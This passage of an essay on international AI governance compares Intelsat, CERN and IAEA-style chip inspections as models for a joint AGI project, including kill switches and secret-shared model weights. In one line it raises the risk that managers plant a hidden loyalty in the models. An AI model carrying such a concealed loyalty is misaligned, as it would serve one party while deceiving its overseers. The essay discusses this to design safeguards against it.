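| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | $17 million |

Intelsat's members tried to agree unanimously and usually did. If they couldn't, a majority decided ordinary matters, so the United States could win alone if enough other members were present. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote. The Europeans could block these by voting together, because the United States could then get only 8.5 points from everyone else. After 60 days, the required margin for some budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then go ahead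 with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, but not alone. The other members could never overrule it, since they had only 39 points between them.

New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but they could hold no more than 17% in total. The American share therefore could not fall below 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but the treaty has 61.0%.)

Each country owned its own ground stations and could freely use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts, except those concerning rockets, which only the United States could supply. A member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed and its share of the cost of existing contracts. Slotten (2015) notes in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* that countries outside Intelsat could still lease channels, so a member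 that left did not have to lose the service.

### From 61% to 22%

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969. The United States had won its majority quickly by promising to negotiate permanent terms later, when both sides expected Europe to be in a stronger position. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition lasting until 1979. It also created an assembly in which every country had one vote, while a board with votes weighted by shares handled daily business.

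| Year | American share | Member countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61.0% | 19 |
| 1973 | At most 40% | 85 |
| 1996 | 19% | 139 |
| 2001 | 21.8% | 148 |

The later figures come from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Its *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996) notes that Comsat was still the largest shareholder at 19%. Comsat's share probably fell mainly because new members joined and made more use of the satellites.

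By then Intelsat was losing customers to private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables, and its many members were slow to agree on a response. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to support it. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company, and members received shares in proportion to their investment. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) reports that a small treaty body remained to make sure poor and remote countries kept their service. In August 2004 the company's board approved a sale to four private investors, which would end the former members' ownership. GAD's banks, by contrast, still own their data-centre company.

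Intelsat shows that a dominant country can accept limits on its power and later keep a promise to give up its majority. It is weaker evidence that rivals can trust one another, because its founders were mostly American allies and none of them could have used a telephone satellite to overpower the rest. The United States kept the United Nations out of the first negotiations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them, and in 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies founded their own system, Intersputnik.

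### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill adapted the model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The note is tentative, and MacAskill expects many of its details to be wrong, but it includes a draft treaty. The proposed project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, although Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, because including Taiwan would make China less likely to join later.

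| Holder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that follow the rules, including non-members | 10% | Not specified |
| Later members, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass major decisions without the support of any later member.

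If companies bought the whole 23% and couldn't vote on it, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It would then have a two-thirds majority by itself and need only the consent of five other founders, which the second condition requires. The draft treaty at the end of the note leaves that condition out. A real treaty would have to restore it or fix the American vote at 52%.

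Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. MacAskill expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If founders paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay $520 billion for such a run and the other eight founders an average of about $19 billion each.

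Countries that kept to the training limit would share 10% of the project's equity even if they never joined. They would also get access to some of its models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year in profit, the 10% would come to $100 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world. The equal half would give each of 190 countries about $263 million, which is about $26,000 per person in a country of 10,000 people but about 18 cents per person in India. Countries that broke the limit would lose these benefits and be unable to trade in AI products with members.

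### Kill switches and a divided key

Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. An American government could therefore send troops into half the data centres once AGI existed. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the machines.

A lot depends on how many of the nine leaders would have to agree to a shutdown. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt the project over an unrelated quarrel, while requiring all nine would let the United States veto its own shutdown. Requiring three or four would avoid both problems, but engineers would still have to build a switch that the country hosting the machines couldn't secretly disconnect.

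The project would also encrypt its model weights, if technically feasible, so that at least six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. It could do this with a standard method called secret sharing. The project would draw a random curve of a type that six points determine exactly, with the secret key as its starting height, and give each founder one point. Any six founders could redraw the curve and find the key, but five could learn nothing about it.

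Encryption protects a model's weights better in storage than in use. Chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a host that controls the building might be able to copy them then. The weights of a large model fit on an ordinary disk, so a member that copied them could leave with most of what the project had built, whereas a member leaving Intelsat couldn't take a satellite with it.

### CERN's single site

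Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to do physics that none of them could easily afford alone. It now has 25 member states and a site on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Members pay according to national income, but each has one vote on the council, so the largest contributor can't dominate it. CERN's founding convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results public.

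A single site has clear advantages for AI. Members' scientists would work side by side, which makes secret projects harder to hide, and inspectors would have one place to watch. Barnett estimates that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be enough to train a current frontier model. At 1.1 kilowatts each, they would need 110 megawatts, which is manageable given that CERN's accelerators already draw up to about 200.

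The rest of the CERN model fits AI badly. Countries trust one another at CERN partly because a new particle has no obvious military or commercial use, so nobody loses much when the laboratory publishes its results. Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model would be irreversible, so a joint AI laboratory would need strict secrecy, and its members would have to trust whoever guarded the site. CERN's neutrality also has limits, since it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

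Forethought prefers Intelsat to CERN as a model because AGI would be mostly a commercial product, but it does not claim that Intelsat is clearly better. CERN's equal votes would protect small members much more, but the United States would be less likely to accept them. Europe already combines the two approaches for its joint supercomputers, with votes that depend partly on how much members pay.

### Counting chips like uranium

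Countries could also leave AI development where it is and set up a body to inspect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, does this for nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their uranium and plutonium and let the agency's inspectors check the declarations. The inspectors add what a site received to its opening stock, subtract what it shipped out, and compare the result with the amount they find there.

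The same calculation works for chips. Suppose a country declares 500,000 AI chips in January, buys 200,000 during the year and scraps or exports 50,000. Inspectors should find 650,000 in December. If they find 630,000, the missing 20,000 could be enough to train a frontier model, since Barnett puts the minimum at 10,000. To detect a shortfall of 10,000, the count would have to be accurate to within about 1.5%.

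Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. Inspectors would need monitoring equipment that could distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing company or military secrets. Barnett suggests that if nobody trusted that equipment, countries could disconnect their chips from power and let inspectors from rival states confirm this. That would be convincing, but the countries would lose all the income the chips could earn. Inspectors might also interview leading researchers regularly, because a secret project would need to recruit some of them.

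Military sites are the hardest to check for AI chips. A country with none in its bases would still have to prove this to its rivals, who would want to look inside. Some governments might also stockpile chips before an agreement began. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had similar trouble in Iraq, where they missed a secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries have since given the agency wider rights to visit undeclared sites.

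The International Atomic Energy Agency can't punish violators. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto. Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also too easy. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A similar body for AI would let governments see much more of what companies and other governments were doing, but it would leave the machines and the profits with their current owners.

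### A project without the United States

Forethought suggests that a few medium-sized democracies could form a coalition without waiting for the United States, then negotiate with it as a group, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. If the negotiations failed, they could build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European consortium that challenged American aircraft makers. They might also buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only within an international project.

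The eight founders other than the United States could afford to catch up with OpenAI once. At the chip and building prices of a 5-megawatt community site, matching OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would cost $54 billion to $81 billion, or $7 billion to $10 billion each. But keeping up with OpenAI's fourfold growth for one more year would cost another $160 billion or more, unless chips became much cheaper.

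These countries have more bargaining power over the supply of chips. The Dutch and South Korean governments could threaten to withhold ASML's lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, or to let China buy them. But the threat is risky because Washington could retaliate through ASML's American subsidiary, which supplies the light sources for ASML's best machines, and most of these countries also rely on the United States for defence.

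A cheaper alternative is to leave development to companies, encourage investors around the world to buy shares in them, and protect those investors from expropriation. This would spread income more widely but give other countries little control, because thousands of small foreign shareholders rarely vote together.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This would not require a joint company. A government with frontier AI hardware on its territory could at least tax it, inspect it or cut its power.

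### Paris and the United Nations

As of late 2026, no international body builds or inspects frontier AI. Governments have agreed only on voluntary statements, the latest being the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

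About 50 people took part in the talks in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the main AI companies. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents and accountability for developers. The declaration's signers also promised ways to shut systems down. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

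The commitments are weak. The call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked means of enforcement. Outside tests and shared warnings would still let more people see what developers are doing, and sharing warnings regularly could make it easier to agree on inspections later. But the promises do not change who owns the machines or earns the money, and the absence of Google, the largest owner of AI compute, is a serious gap.

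On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, Al Jazeera reported. That is very short, given that Intelsat took two years to get from the American law to the interim agreement with a small group of mostly friendly countries. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Unlike the Paris talks, the United Nations and the G20 both include the United States and China, which makes agreement harder but more useful.

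### A single project to capture

An international project meant to prevent anyone from dominating AI could itself become the most powerful organisation in the world. Forethought wants such a project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down without being overtaken. But anyone who took control of it, whether a member government, the project's managers or the company that built the models, would then face no competitor of similar strength.

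Intelsat's history gives this objection some support. Its owners were often state telephone monopolies that decided, or helped decide, whether a competing satellite company could operate in their countries. Private competitors had to show Intelsat their plans and convince it that they would not cause it significant economic harm. Intelsat also had immunity from lawsuits and paid little tax. GAO cites an analysis that found Intelsat's owners generally charged large markups. Competition eventually grew because governments let private companies in and cables improved. An AGI project that enforced a ban on competing models might face no such outside pressure.

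MacAskill replies that the project should be compared with what would otherwise happen. If the alternative is a project run by the United States alone, a coalition is safer, because every member fears the others and will insist on checks. A majority of democratic leaders is also less likely to want dictatorship than a single leader is. If the leaders of the nine founding countries each independently had a 10% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least six did would be about 1 in 16,000. The true figure would be higher because political movements spread between countries, but it should still be well below 10%.

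That calculation applies only to decisions that need six founders, and only while members obey the rules. The six-founder requirement wouldn't stop the United States from using its simple majority to appoint friendly managers, who might then plant a hidden loyalty in the models. Under the draft treaty, the project's rules would forbid training AI to be loyal to any one country or person, which is a good rule if outside auditors can check compliance.

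The reply is much less convincing if the alternative is several private companies under good regulation. MacAskill accepts that a joint project would be more centralised than that, and counts concentration of power among the main reasons to doubt the idea. Whether a joint project is worth the risk also depends on how much power AGI gives its owner. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes one possibility in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments adjust, so that a monopoly would have been an unnecessary risk.

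### Why the leading countries might stay out

The United States joined Intelsat because it needed other countries to build ground stations and agree on radio frequencies, and because a purely American network would have been poor propaganda. American AI companies don't need foreign ground stations, and most of the largest owners of AI chips are American. If the United States joined an AI institution modelled on Intelsat, it would be giving allies a veto over major decisions about a technology in which its own companies lead.

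Forethought lists several things the United States would gain in return, including money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. The United States would also keep a majority of votes on most questions. The chip supply is probably the most persuasive incentive, since the country depends on allies much more for AI than it did for satellites. But it can already buy what it needs from them, so a secure supply would persuade it only if they credibly threatened to stop selling.

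China would have even less reason to join. It couldn't be a founder, and as a later member it could buy only part of the remaining 23%. In exchange, it would have to stop training frontier models outside a project in which the United States had the largest vote. Keeping its share of the 10% and its access to trade might persuade it to accept the training limit, but only if it believed the United States would honour the agreement once AGI existed. An inspection agreement between equals would be easier for China to accept than a minority share in an American-led company.

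The leaders' incentives could change if they believed AI was about to improve extremely fast. Other countries might then fear losing all influence and make threats that seem implausible today, such as attacks on data centres. The leading country would be more willing to offer something in return for their cooperation, but it would also have more to gain by developing the technology alone. Forethought thinks American leaders are less likely to expect such rapid improvement than to treat AI as important in the way electricity was. MacAskill still recommends working out the details now, because there may be little time to write a careful treaty if political opinion changes suddenly.
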